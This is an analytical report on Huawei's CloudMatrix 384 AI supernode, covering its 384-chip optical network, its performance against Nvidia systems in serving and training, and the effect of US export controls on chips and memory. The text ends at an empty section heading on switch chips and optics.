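# Huawei's CloudMatrix 384: compensating for weaker AI chips with large-scale networking, and what it means for limits on interconnect

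## What is CloudMatrix 384, and how does it join 384 chips?

CloudMatrix 384 is an AI computer system that the Chinese company Huawei launched in March 2025. It joins 384 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips through a very fast, mostly optical network, so that software can use them almost as one machine. Analysts usually compare it with the GB200 NVL72, a rack in which the American company Nvidia joins 72 of its Blackwell chips. According to *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, an analysis by Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Huawei's system uses about five times as many chips, each with about a third of the performance of a Blackwell. On paper, it can therefore do more computation than Nvidia's system, but it also draws several times the power.

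In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, a keynote speech for Huawei, Xu (2025) called the machine the Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD and used "CloudMatrix384" only for the cloud service that Huawei runs on it. Analysts mostly call both CloudMatrix 384. Xu said that Huawei had deployed more than 300 of these machines for over 20 customers by September 2025.

Huawei took this route because it lacks access to the best chip manufacturing. US export controls restrict sales to China of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, found in 2026 that the best process in mass production at SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, fits about half as many transistors into a square millimetre as the process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Much of the 910C's silicon nonetheless came from abroad. Xu said that mainland China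 will lag in manufacturing for a relatively long time, so Huawei has to get its computing power from the processes it can use. It does this by joining many chips into what it calls supernodes or SuperPoDs.

### Why AI chips need a fast network

An AI chip of this kind is a package containing several pieces of silicon. One or more compute dies do the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside them hold the data and supply it to them. Engineers measure arithmetic speed in PFLOPS, or quadrillions of operations per second. The figure is hard to interpret without the number format, because a chip that supports 8-bit numbers (FP8) natively can process more of them per second than it can 16-bit numbers (BF16).

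Large models do not fit on one chip. DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that Huawei uses to test CloudMatrix 384, has 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. At two bytes each, they take up about 1.3 terabytes. An Ascend 910C has 128 gigabytes of HBM, so the parameters alone would fill more than ten chips, leaving no room for working data. Engineers therefore have to divide the work among many chips, and how they divide it determines how much data the chips must send one another.

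In training, engineers commonly give each group of chips a full copy of the model and its own share of the data. In each step, every group computes a gradient, a list of how much each parameter should change, and the groups must average their gradients before starting the next step. Engineers can also put successive layers of the model on different chips, each passing its intermediate results to the next. Both methods work on a fairly modest network because the transfers are infrequent or small, and the chips can do some of them while they compute.

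Splitting a single layer across chips (tensor parallelism) puts much more demand on the network. Each chip holds only part of each layer's result and must combine it with the parts on other chips before the next layer can begin. Expert parallelism is similarly demanding. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few for each token (a word or piece of a word). DeepSeek-R1 has 256 routed experts in each mixture-of-experts layer and picks eight per token. When the experts are spread over many chips, each token's data must travel to the chips that hold its eight experts, and the outputs must travel back, at every such layer.

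The share of time chips spend communicating depends on the model and the hardware. *StrataCL* (Hu, Qin and colleagues, 2026), a paper with several Huawei co-authors about communication software for CloudMatrix 384, puts it at roughly 10 to 40% of total time when a large language model runs on many chips, and 30 to 45% in training.

Data centres use two kinds of network for the two kinds of traffic. The faster one connects a limited group of chips, called the scale-up domain, and engineers try to keep tensor and expert parallelism inside it. A slower scale-out network connects the domains to each other. According to Epoch AI's figures for Nvidia's current 72-chip rack, each chip can send 900 gigabytes per second (GB/s) to the others in the rack but only 100 GB/s beyond it. In many older clusters, the scale-up domain was a single server. CloudMatrix 384 extends it to 384 chips in 16 racks.

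### From the chip to the node

The most detailed public account of the hardware is *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), by Huawei engineers and their partners at the company SiliconFlow. The figures that follow come from the paper's first version, published in June 2025.

Each Ascend 910C chip contains two identical compute dies. Each die does about 376 trillion BF16 operations per second, so the chip does about 752 trillion (0.752 PFLOPS). Each die has seven links to the scale-up network, which Huawei calls the Unified Bus (UB). Each link carries 224 gigabits per second, or 28 GB/s, in each direction, which gives 196 GB/s per die and 392 GB/s per chip. That is less than half of what a Blackwell chip gets inside its rack, but Huawei's network connects more chips.

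Each node, Huawei's equivalent of a server, holds eight of these chips, four Huawei Kunpeng general-purpose processors (CPUs) and seven UB switch chips. A switch chip takes in data on one port and forwards it through another. The node's switch chips form the first tier of the network, and everything else on the node connects to them. Huawei's *Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD* documentation describes the same arrangement but calls the links HCCS and counts each die as a processor, so a node has 16 processors instead of eight chips.

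### The second tier, and why it does not block

Forty-eight nodes fill 12 compute racks, four to a rack. Four more racks, the communication racks, hold only the second-tier switches. Huawei has divided these switches into seven sub-planes, one for each of the seven switch chips on a node. Switch chip one on every node connects only to sub-plane one, chip two only to sub-plane two, and so on.

A sub-plane consists of 16 switch chips with 48 ports each. Every first-tier switch chip has 16 links upward, one to each second-tier switch chip in its sub-plane. The count then comes out exactly:

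- From below, 48 nodes with 16 links each bring 768 links into a sub-plane.
- Above, 16 switch chips with 48 ports each offer 768 ports.

No port is idle and no link has to share one. The bandwidth matches too. A first-tier switch chip has 16 links of 28 GB/s going up, or 448 GB/s. Below it are the node's 16 dies, and if each die has one of its seven links to each of the seven switch chips, they can push exactly 448 GB/s into it. All 384 chips can therefore send to chips on other nodes at full speed at the same time, which is what engineers mean by a non-blocking network. (They cannot all send to the *same* chip at full speed, since the receiver's own links would fill up.)

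By the paper's figures, a node's uplinks have just enough bandwidth for its AI chips, with none left over for its four CPUs, which have about 160 GB/s of UB bandwidth each. If the CPUs and the AI chips all sent data out of the node at their maximum rate, the uplinks could carry only about five-sixths of it. The network as a whole is therefore not quite "non-blocking", though this should rarely matter because the AI chips carry most of the heavy traffic.

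The port count also explains the number 384. Each node needs one port on every second-tier switch chip. Those switch chips have 48 ports, so the system can hold at most 48 nodes of eight AI chips each, or 384 in total. To connect more with the same switches, Huawei would have to add another tier or stop guaranteeing full speed, and it does the latter in its much larger successor systems. Zuo and colleagues calculated that a 384-chip system needs the same number of switches per AI chip as systems of 192 or 288, because each of these sizes uses every port.

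### Three networks side by side

The UB network is one of three in the machine. Zuo and colleagues call them planes, and each has its own job.

| Plane | What it joins | Bandwidth, one direction | Main uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| UB | All 384 AI chips and 192 CPUs | 392 GB/s per AI chip | Tensor and expert parallelism, shared memory |
| RDMA | AI chips only, including those in other supernodes | 50 GB/s (400 gigabits) per AI chip | Scale-out: training across supernodes, moving stored context between chips |
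| VPC | Nodes and the wider data centre | 50 GB/s (400 gigabits) per node | Management, storage, outside users |

RDMA (remote direct memory access) is a standard way for one machine to read or write another's memory without occupying the other machine's CPU. A VPC (virtual private cloud) is a cloud provider's ordinary network. A chip that needs data from another supernode has about an eighth of the bandwidth it has inside its own. Bandwidth therefore drops sharply at the edge of CloudMatrix 384, as it does at the edge of Nvidia's rack, but the supernode holds more chips than the rack.

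The UB network gives the whole system a single set of memory addresses. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (xDeepServe team, Huawei, 2025) describes how the team's software uses these addresses to send data. Cores on the sending chip write the data straight into a reserved area of the receiving chip's memory and update a small marker there. The receiving chip keeps checking the marker and, when the marker changes, copies the data out and writes back an acknowledgement. No CPU handles the data. For transfers under a megabyte between chips on different nodes, the whole exchange took less than 20 microseconds (millionths of a second).

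### How even is the network?

Two chips on the same node reach each other through one switch chip. Data moving between nodes passes through three: one on the sender's node, one in a communication rack and one on the receiver's node. If the extra switches slowed transfers much, software would have to treat each node as a separate unit, and a 384-chip domain would lose much of its purpose.

Zuo and colleagues reported that the detour reduces bandwidth by less than 3% and adds less than 1 microsecond of delay, and they judged the effect on AI workloads negligible. Hu and colleagues published less favorable measurements in July 2026.

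| Between two AI chips | Zuo and colleagues, 2025 (reads) | Hu and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Same node | 167 GB/s, 1.2 microseconds | 170 GB/s, 0.7 microseconds |
| Different nodes | 164 GB/s, 1.9 microseconds | 150 GB/s, 2.1 microseconds |

In the newer figures, bandwidth falls by about 12% and delay triples. Neither paper explains the difference, which may come from how each team ran its test. The absolute numbers are fairly close, and both show a network much more uniform than the usual one, where links are fast within a server and slow between servers. But Hu and colleagues found that the cores assigned to distant transfers finish well after the others, which delays the whole operation, so they wrote software to rebalance the load.

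They also found that a die gets 95% of the peak bandwidth only when 24 of its 48 vector cores are busy issuing transfers. The chip could otherwise use those cores for computing, so using the fast network takes away some of a weak chip's already limited computing power. To avoid this, they moved the copying to a separate engine on the chip.

### Why the links are optical

CloudMatrix 384 fills sixteen racks, too many to connect with copper cables. Electrical signals fade with distance, and they fade sooner at higher speeds. According to *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (2026), at 200 gigabits per second per lane, plain copper cables cannot cover the usual distance between racks unless extra chips regenerate the signal on the way, which uses more power and adds delay. Xu put the limit for copper at two cabinets. Nvidia can use copper throughout because it keeps its 72 chips in one rack, but Huawei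 had to use optical fibre. A fibre link needs an optical transceiver at each end, a module that turns electrical signals into light and back.

Patel and colleagues counted 6,912 transceivers of 400 gigabits per second (400G) in one CloudMatrix 384, and said that the vast majority serve the scale-up network. Their figure of 14 per chip puts 5,376 in that network, which would leave 1,536 for the scale-out network.

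Sources disagree about whether the design uses any copper. Patel and colleagues summed it up as "100% Optics, 0% Copper", whereas Epoch AI wrote that Huawei uses copper within a rack and optics between racks. Zuo and colleagues name neither material in their description of the hardware, but their wiring plan mostly settles the question. Nodes connect to one another only through the second tier, which is entirely in the communication racks. Even two neighbouring nodes in one compute rack exchange data through a different rack, so there are no node-to-node cables inside a compute rack that could be copper.

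The transceiver count fits this reading. Each node has seven switch chips with 16 uplinks each, or 112 in total. If one 400G module carries two uplinks (448 gigabits per second, slightly over its nominal rate), a node needs 56 modules, and the switches at the far end need another 56. Over 48 nodes that makes 5,376, which matches SemiAnalysis's figure exactly. Architects' Tech Alliance's *Inside Huawei Atlas 900A3 SuperPoD (CM384) Supernode Wiring Scheme* also lists 56 optical ports per node for this network. It is a condensed repost and weak evidence alone, but it agrees with the arithmetic from two better sources.

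All 5,376 modules are at the ends of the uplinks, leaving none for the short connections between a chip and the switch chips on its own node, so those connections are almost certainly electrical. Both descriptions can therefore be right, because the scale-up network has no copper cables but does have copper wiring inside each node. Epoch AI's phrase would mislead only a reader who pictured bundles of copper cable joining the nodes of a rack, as in Nvidia's design.

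### The design that Nvidia dropped

Nvidia announced a similar system in 2022, the DGX H100 NVL256, or "Ranger", which would have joined 256 chips through two tiers of switches and many optical transceivers. Nvidia never put it into production. Patel and colleagues attribute this to its cost, power consumption and unreliability, all of which they trace to the transceivers and the second tier of switches.

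Active optical cables fail up to 100 times as often as short copper ones, according to reports cited in *Towards Scale-Up Networking*. *SHIFT* (2025), a paper on network faults, says Alibaba attributes 6.7% of all its training failures to optics. That paper mainly discusses the optics that link servers to the scale-out network, and CloudMatrix 384 adds 14 optical modules per chip on top of that kind of network. A fault in the scale-up network can stall work on many chips at once, and the xDeepServe team had to build software that constantly probes the links and recomputes only the tokens spoiled by a brief fault. Huawei's engineers would plainly prefer fewer optical modules, which they described in *UB-Mesh* (2025) as expensive and less stable than electrical cables. That paper sets out the design that CloudMatrix 384 was a precursor to, and estimates that short electrical cables could make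 up 86.7% of all its cables.

In 2025 Huawei extended its scale-up domain beyond the reach of copper, which Nvidia had declined to do, because Huawei's alternatives were worse. Epoch AI points out that Nvidia's chips are powerful enough to keep much of the heaviest communication within a group of 72. A CloudMatrix compute rack holds 32 chips, each with about a third of the computing power of a Blackwell. Copper can span two racks, which would have limited Huawei's domain to 64 chips at most, with the computing power of about 21 Blackwells, compared with the 72 in Nvidia's single rack.

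## How far does the network make up for weaker chips?

On paper, the 384 chips that Huawei joins with optical links have the combined arithmetic speed of about 120 Blackwells. The share of that speed the machine delivers on real models is harder to establish, and the published evidence is better for running models than for training them.

### The comparison on paper

Patel and colleagues published their comparison with the GB200 NVL72 in April 2025. They put CloudMatrix 384 at 300 PFLOPS in dense BF16 ("dense" means that the figure excludes any speedup from skipping zeros) and called this "almost double" Nvidia's figure. Nvidia's rack does about 180, so 1.7 times is more accurate. *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, a Tom's Hardware report on their analysis, lists the figures for each chip. Multiplying each per-chip ratio by 5.33 (384 chips divided by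 72) gives the ratio for the whole system.

| | Ascend 910C | Blackwell | Ratio per chip | Ratio per system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 speed | 780 TFLOPS | 2,500 TFLOPS | 0.31 | 1.7 |
| HBM capacity | 128 GB | 192 GB | 0.67 | 3.6 |
| HBM bandwidth | 3.2 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 0.40 | 2.1 |
| Scale-up bandwidth, one direction | 350 GB/s | 900 GB/s | 0.39 | 2.1 |
| Share of system power | 1.46 kW | 2.01 kW | 0.72 | 3.9 |

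Huawei's advantage is largest in memory capacity because the 910C trails least there. With Huawei's own figure of 752 TFLOPS (0.752 PFLOPS) per chip, the system total falls to 289 PFLOPS and the lead in arithmetic falls to 1.6 times.

The last row divides each system's total power, 559 and 145 kilowatts, by its number of chips. A 910C with its share of the network and other equipment draws 72% as much power as a Blackwell does, but performs only 31% as many operations. Each operation therefore takes about 2.3 times the power. Patel and colleagues give slightly worse ratios: 4.1 times the power in total and 2.5 times per operation. All the power ratios in the news report are about 6% lower than theirs, as they would be if SemiAnalysis had revised one of the two power figures after publication. (The analysis also has 2.6 in its subtitle, which fits neither set.)

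Huawei's lead in arithmetic also depends on the number format. According to Zuo and colleagues, the 910C handles 16-bit numbers and 8-bit integers (INT8) but has no native support for 8-bit floating point (FP8). INT8 works well for running a trained model but much less well for training one. Blackwell runs FP8 at about twice its BF16 speed, so a customer who trains in FP8 gets about 360 PFLOPS from an NVL72, more than CloudMatrix 384 offers in BF16. Blackwell doubles its speed again with 4-bit numbers, a format the 910C lacks.

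### Is electricity really no constraint?

Patel and colleagues argued that the extra power is "relevant but not a limiting factor in China". They wrote that since 2011 the country has added as much generating capacity as the entire US grid contains, but that it cannot easily get advanced chips. A designer with plenty of electricity can spread a system over many racks and connect them with optics that use a lot of power.

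Where power is cheap, a year's electricity probably costs far less than the chips. One system running at 559 kilowatts all year uses about 4,900 megawatt-hours. Tom's Hardware reported prices as low as $56 per megawatt-hour in some Chinese regions in 2025, and at that price the electricity would cost about $275,000. Epoch AI assumes a price of around $20,000 for the Ascend 950DT, a newer Huawei chip, so 384 of them would cost $7.7 million. If the 910C costs about as much, a year's electricity comes to about 4% of the price of the chips.

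Huawei's supernodes would also use little of the generating capacity China adds each year. In September 2026 Huawei announced that it had deployed more than 1,000 Ascend 910C supernodes, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). A thousand full-size systems would draw about 560 megawatts, roughly half the output of a large nuclear reactor. The US grid has more than 1,000 gigawatts of capacity, so if China has added that much since 2011, it has added an average of over 70 gigawatts a year. All of Huawei's 910C supernodes together would use less than 1% of one year's addition. National capacity does not guarantee a connection at any particular site, but the power is at least easy to distribute within a building, because Huawei's system averages 35 kilowatts per rack, while Nvidia's concentrates 145 kilowatts in one.

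The other half of the argument, that China lacks silicon, is less favourable to the design, because CloudMatrix 384 uses a great deal of it. Epoch AI puts each of the 910C's two compute dies at about 665 square millimetres, while Blackwell's two dies are each close to the manufacturing limit of about 850. Over the whole system, Huawei uses about 4.2 times as much compute silicon as Nvidia and 3.6 times as much HBM, for 1.7 times the BF16 speed. Cheap electricity makes the network affordable, but the network does not ease the shortage of chips and memory, which limits how many of these systems Huawei can build.

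### Serving DeepSeek-R1

The 300 PFLOPS total is the sum of what the 384 chips can do individually, so it would be the same if they weren't connected. The network helps by reducing the time chips spend waiting for one another's data, and only tests on real models can measure how much it helps.

In the most detailed test, Huawei and its partner SiliconFlow ran DeepSeek-R1 on 256 of the 384 chips in one system. They divided the chips between the two phases of serving a model, as Zuo and colleagues describe. In the first phase, prefill, the model can process all the tokens in the user's prompt together, so arithmetic speed matters most. In the second, decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, and the chips must read parameters and stored context from memory again for each new token, so memory bandwidth usually limits speed.

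The team gave prefill 96 chips, in six groups of 16, and decode the other 160. Those 160 chips contain 320 dies, and the team placed exactly one expert on each die at every mixture-of-experts layer:

- 256 dies hold the model's routed experts, one each.
- 32 dies hold copies of the shared expert, which processes every token.
- 32 dies hold spare copies of routed experts, to relieve the busiest ones.

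Placing one expert on each die suits a system of many weak chips. All the experts run at the same time, and each die reads only one set of parameters from memory for the whole batch of tokens it receives. A die with several experts has to run them in turn, reading each one's parameters.

This arrangement generates a lot of network traffic. A token's data at each layer is 7,168 numbers. The software reduces each number to 8 bits before sending them to an expert in a 7.5-kilobyte message, and the expert's 16-bit output takes 14 kilobytes to send back. With eight routed experts, that adds up to about 170 kilobytes per token at every layer that uses them, spread over hundreds of dies. On a conventional cluster, most of this traffic would have to cross the slower scale-out network.

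The team compared its results with published figures for two older Nvidia chips, the H100 and the H800 (a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China). The H100 figures were for chips running the open-source serving software SGLang, and the H800 figures were from DeepSeek's own use of the chip.

| | Prefill, tokens/s per chip | Prefill, tokens/s per TFLOPS | Decode, tokens/s per chip | Decode, tokens/s per TFLOPS |
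|---|---|---|---|---|
| CloudMatrix 384, default | 5,655 | 3.76 | 1,943 | 1.29 |
| CloudMatrix 384, perfect balance | 6,688 | 4.45 | – | – |
| H100 with SGLang, default | 6,288 | 3.18 | 2,172 | 1.10 |
| H100 with SGLang, perfect balance | 7,417 | 3.75 | – | – |
| H800, DeepSeek's profiling data | 7,839 | 3.96 | 2,325 | 1.17 |
| H800, DeepSeek's live service | 4,026 | 2.03 | 1,850 | 0.93 |

Huawei's headline figure for prefill, 6,688 tokens per second per chip, is a projection that assumes every expert receives an equal share of the tokens, which does not happen in real traffic. In the default set-up, the measured rate was 5,655. The decode figure of 1,943 tokens per second per chip comes with a delay of 49.4 milliseconds per token, so each user receives about 20 tokens a second. When the team tightened the limit on this delay to 15 milliseconds, output fell to 538. In both Huawei's decode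 test and the SGLang test, the software guesses one token ahead, and the testers assumed that 70% of the guesses are right.

Huawei's claim to beat Nvidia is about efficiency per TFLOPS, not speed. It divides each chip's measured speed by its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, which is about 1,500 TFLOPS for the 910C and just under 2,000 for the H100. The 910C has 76% of the H100's peak and ran at about 90% of the H100's speed in both prefill and decode. That is a good result for a weaker chip, but dividing by arithmetic speed favors the 910C in decode, where memory bandwidth matters more and the two chips are nearly equal (3.2 TB/s against about 3.35). On the other hand, the H100's SGLang test used larger batches, which raise output, and took 55.6 milliseconds per token, which exceeds the 50-millisecond limit Huawei set for itself.

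A side experiment gives a better idea of what the network contributes. Engineers can hide communication time by splitting a batch in two and computing on one half while the other half's data travels. On CloudMatrix 384 this raised decode output by only 6 to 9%, whereas SGLang's developers cited a 35% gain on H100 clusters. Zuo and colleagues attribute the difference to Huawei's faster network, which leaves less waiting time to hide. The two teams used different software, so this is not a controlled comparison, but the explanation is plausible and the difference is large.

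All of these baselines are from the H100 generation, so the test does not show how CloudMatrix 384 compares with the NVL72, which it beats on paper. The NVL72 also has a fast network, and its 72 chips are much faster. The test does show that a large model can run across 320 dies at a useful speed without much loss of quality. On 16 benchmarks, the 8-bit version of DeepSeek-R1 scored about the same as DeepSeek's official service.

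### Training

Training is a harder test because thousands of chips have to stay synchronised for weeks. Engineers measure training efficiency by model FLOPs utilisation, the share of the chips' peak arithmetic speed used for calculations the model needs.

In an early result from May 2025, *Pangu Ultra MoE* reported that Huawei had trained a 718-billion-parameter model on about 6,000 Ascend chips at 30% utilisation, with results comparable to DeepSeek-R1's. It is unclear whether those chips were in CloudMatrix 384 systems, which Huawei had launched only two months earlier.

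DeepSeek had a worse experience. According to a second-hand account from Epoch AI, the company tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips and could not complete a run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help, so it went back to Nvidia. If the account is right, the difficulty in 2025 was getting Ascend to work for anyone other than Huawei, whose engineers know the chips and their software in detail.

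Since then, organisations other than Huawei have trained large models on Ascend, though often with its help. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025), a joint paper by the state-owned operator China Telecom and Huawei, describes models with 105 billion to over a trillion parameters, all trained entirely on Ascend. *TeleChat to Xing4* (November 2026), from China Telecom's Xingchen AGI Lab, describes a model with 285 billion parameters that the lab pretrained on 8,192 Ascend 910C cards. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. The lab calls its hardware an "A3 cluster", and Huawei sells CloudMatrix 384 as the Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD, so the cards were probably in these machines.

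That run would have needed more than 21 full CloudMatrix systems, so the fast network could carry only part of the traffic. The lab placed the model's data with the faster and slower links in mind, and gained 16.1% in speed by no longer dividing the layers into successive stages. It also designed the model around the 910C, which is good at multiplying matrices but comparatively weak in other arithmetic and in memory bandwidth. Choosing 45 wide layers over 60 narrower ones made training about 10% faster. The people who design the models therefore make up for some of the weakness of Huawei's chips.

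Larger clusters can lose more speed to delays, because one late processor can hold up all the others in its group and a bigger cluster has more processors that can be late. When the lab reserved CPU cores for training, so that other programs could not delay the instructions to the AI chips, a cluster of 512 chips gained 1 to 2% in speed, while the cluster of 8,192 gained 5 to 10%.

*SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a report by the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, shows most clearly where the time goes. The institute's team further trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on CloudMatrix 384. With the openly available software recipe, utilisation was only 11.67%. Communication took up 52% of the chips' working time, more than the 30 to 45% that Hu and colleagues considered typical of training.

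Little of this was expert traffic. Sending tokens to experts and back took 7.6% of the total time, which the team credited to the fast interconnect. Most of the rest came from two sources:

- **Combining results and gradients (25%).** Each die has only 64 gigabytes of memory to itself, so the recipe split individual layers over four dies, which then had to keep merging their results.
- **Passing data between stages (19%).** Much of this was waiting, because some stages had more work than others. More bandwidth would not cure that.

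The team nearly tripled utilisation, to 34.22%, by changing only the software on the same hardware. They divided the model differently, overlapped communication with computation and rewrote slow routines, one of which became almost 12 times faster.

Whether Huawei's lead on paper holds in practice also depends on utilisation. At 34%, a CloudMatrix 384 delivers about 103 PFLOPS of useful BF16 arithmetic. To match that, an NVL72 would need 57% utilisation in BF16, high for a model of this kind, but only 29% if the model were trained in FP8. At the original 11.67%, a CloudMatrix 384 delivers 35 PFLOPS, and an NVL72 would overtake it at 20% utilisation in BF16.

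This result may not be independent of Huawei. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, described what looks like the same project, which according to the Shenzhen government was led by Huawei and used a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910C chips. The work was also post-training, the adjustment of a finished model, which usually takes far less computing than pretraining. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, still described Chinese chipmakers as successful in running models but struggling with training. China Telecom's pretraining run five months later is evidence that they may be able to overcome this difficulty.

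### Software, reliability and use

Zuo and colleagues described moving existing programs to Ascend as "almost friction-free". The Shenzhen team's starting point of 11.67% suggests that a program may be easy to move but run badly afterward. Epoch AI considers Huawei's CANN software years behind CUDA, its Nvidia counterpart. It thinks Huawei could catch up because computing power is scarce in China, which gives Chinese laboratories a strong reason to tune their programs for Ascend and report problems. But it notes that those laboratories still use Nvidia chips when they can get them.

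There is little evidence on reliability. The Shenzhen team reported an 800-step training run with no skipped or invalid steps, but the run used a smaller model and only eight nodes (64 chips). *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号* (陶, 2026) cites a much larger run, the training of Meta's Llama 3.1 on 16,000 chips, which stopped 419 times in 54 days. A similar count from a long run on CloudMatrix 384, which has thousands of optical modules, would be much better evidence of its reliability than the 800-step run.

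Customers are nevertheless taking the machines. Huawei's count rose from more than 300 in September 2025 to more than 750 by August 2026, according to 陶, and then to 1,000, which Huawei announced in September 2026. If all of them have 384 chips, their combined computing power equals about 300,000 H100s. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 alone. The count also comes from Huawei itself and doesn't cover how heavily the machines are used or what they run.

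Epoch AI wrote in 2026 that Huawei is arguably most competitive with Nvidia in large systems. It thought good system-level engineering could credibly narrow the gap in delivered performance, but found too little evidence from production workloads to assume that this engineering fully makes up for Huawei's weaker chips.

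## Can export controls on chips and networking parts stop this approach?

Export controls have not stopped Huawei from joining weak chips into a powerful system, and limits on how fast a chip may communicate are poorly suited to preventing this. Controls on parts have more effect, because CloudMatrix 384 needs several times as many compute dies as Nvidia's rack and several times as many stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the scarcest part.

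### Limits on a chip's own links

The United States first restricted AI chips by interconnect speed in October 2022. The rule was the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022); the Bureau is the Commerce Department agency that writes US export rules. It set two tests, and a chip came under the new restrictions on sales to China only if it met both:

- **Transfer rate.** The chip can exchange 600 GB/s or more with other chips, counting both directions together. Traffic to memory does not count.
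- **Performance.** The chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, is 4,800 or more. A chip that does 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second scores exactly 4,800.

Nvidia therefore had to get below only one of the limits. It made two chips for China, the A800 and H800, with transfer rates under 600 GB/s (Fortune, 2023). It did not have to make them slower at arithmetic.

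A year later the Bureau dropped the transfer-rate test. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), cited public comments, recent technology and an analysis of the first rule's effects. The full text, the Bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), states more directly that some chips outside the old limits had been found to offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability", meaning that slower links had not held Chinese buyers back enough.

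The 2023 rule uses two numbers. Total processing performance is essentially the old performance score, calculated for whichever number format gives the highest result. Performance density is that score divided by the area of the chip's logic dies in square millimetres. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explained that this roughly measures how advanced the chip is. A data-centre chip needs a full licence if its total processing performance is at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a performance density of at least 5.92. Some chips below those limits need only a notification.

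The Bureau added the density test so that nobody could get around the rule by buying many smaller chips and combining them. Huawei combines many of its own chips in much the same way in CloudMatrix 384, which it launched 17 months later.

US export controls have since partly returned to limiting interconnect speed. On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, or any other chip with the H20's "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". Nvidia had designed the H20, which has modest computing power but a lot of memory, to comply with the 2023 rule. The company took a $4.5 billion charge, mainly for H20 stock it could no longer sell (Nvidia, 2025). By late July the Trump administration had signalled that it might allow the sales, according to Fortune (2025).

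In an August 2025 letter to the commerce secretary, John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, proposed a more systematic approach. US companies could sell China chips at most slightly better than the best that China makes in commercial quantities. The government would compare chips on total processing performance, performance density, memory bandwidth and interconnect speed. Moolenaar also wanted to limit China's total computing power, from imported and domestic chips combined, to 10% of the US total.

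The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect in January, allows case-by-case approval of chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. Exporters must declare a chip's interconnect bandwidth and have an independent laboratory confirm it, but the rule sets no limit on it. The performance limit is about 1.7 times the score of Huawei's Ascend 910C, so American companies can apply to sell China chips that score well above it. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of those to US customers.

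### Why a limit on links misses Huawei

The 910C would have met both tests in the 2022 rule. Its Unified Bus links carry 784 GB/s in both directions combined, and its performance score is about 12,000. But Huawei designed the chip and its links and sells them to customers in China, so no American exporter has to apply for a licence.

The thresholds do affect Huawei when it wants a foreign factory to make its chips. A Chinese company that has used American design software needs a licence to send a foreign manufacturer the design of a chip above the limits. Each of the 910C's two dies scores about 6,000 by itself, so this rule covers them. But CSET pointed out that manufacturers cannot screen a design file for these scores and rely mainly on what the customer tells them.

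A limit on link speed would also target the wrong feature, because the system's strength comes from the number of chips it joins rather than the speed of each chip's links. The US rules add together the performance of chips on the same circuit board, but not of chips on separate boards joined by a network. To restrict such a system, a government has to restrict the supply of its components.

### Compute dies

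Most of the 910C's early silicon came from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that also makes Nvidia's chips. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, another SemiAnalysis report, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) write that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of US controls. In their earlier analysis, Patel and colleagues wrote that Huawei had bought about $500 million of wafers through another company, Sophgo. They calculated that the dies were enough for 800,000 of the older 910B chips and 1.05 million 910Cs. That many 910Cs would fill about 2,700 CloudMatrix systems.

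In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected this stock to run out within nine months. They did not expect a shortage of dies to follow, because SMIC was quickly expanding its advanced capacity, which they projected would reach 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026.

The move to SMIC has nevertheless left Huawei with a less powerful chip. The Ascend 950, its main chip for 2026, has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each, about 40% smaller than the 910C's. Epoch AI thinks the likely reason is that larger dies are more likely to contain defects, which matters more on a less mature process. By Epoch's measure, the 950 has about half the computing power of an H100, while the 910C has about three-quarters. Huawei must therefore connect even more chips to reach the same total computing power.

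### High-bandwidth memory

China could make very little HBM in 2024 and 2025, so Huawei depended on foreign suppliers, above all Samsung. The US government announced controls on HBM on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. By SemiAnalysis's count, China acquired 13 million stacks from all suppliers, and Samsung shipped seven million of them between those two dates.

A 910C uses eight stacks, so 13 million are enough for about 1.6 million chips. That is an upper limit, since it assumes that Huawei got every stack and that every finished package worked. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of the stacks and that 80% of the packages worked, which would reduce the figure to about one million.

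Some HBM also reached China after the controls began. The ban covered HBM stacks shipped on their own but still allowed chips that contained HBM if their computing power was low enough. SemiAnalysis described a scheme in which companies attached HBM to a cheap logic die, shipped the package to China legally and left the buyer to remove the memory. It believed this route had closed by September 2025 but that there could be others.

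China's own HBM production is growing from a small base. SemiAnalysis forecast that CXMT, China's largest memory manufacturer, would make about two million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910C chips. It also reported that in trade talks China had asked the United States to relax the HBM controls, but not for more access to TSMC or lithography tools. If so, the Chinese government also regards memory as the tightest constraint.

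### Switch chips and optics

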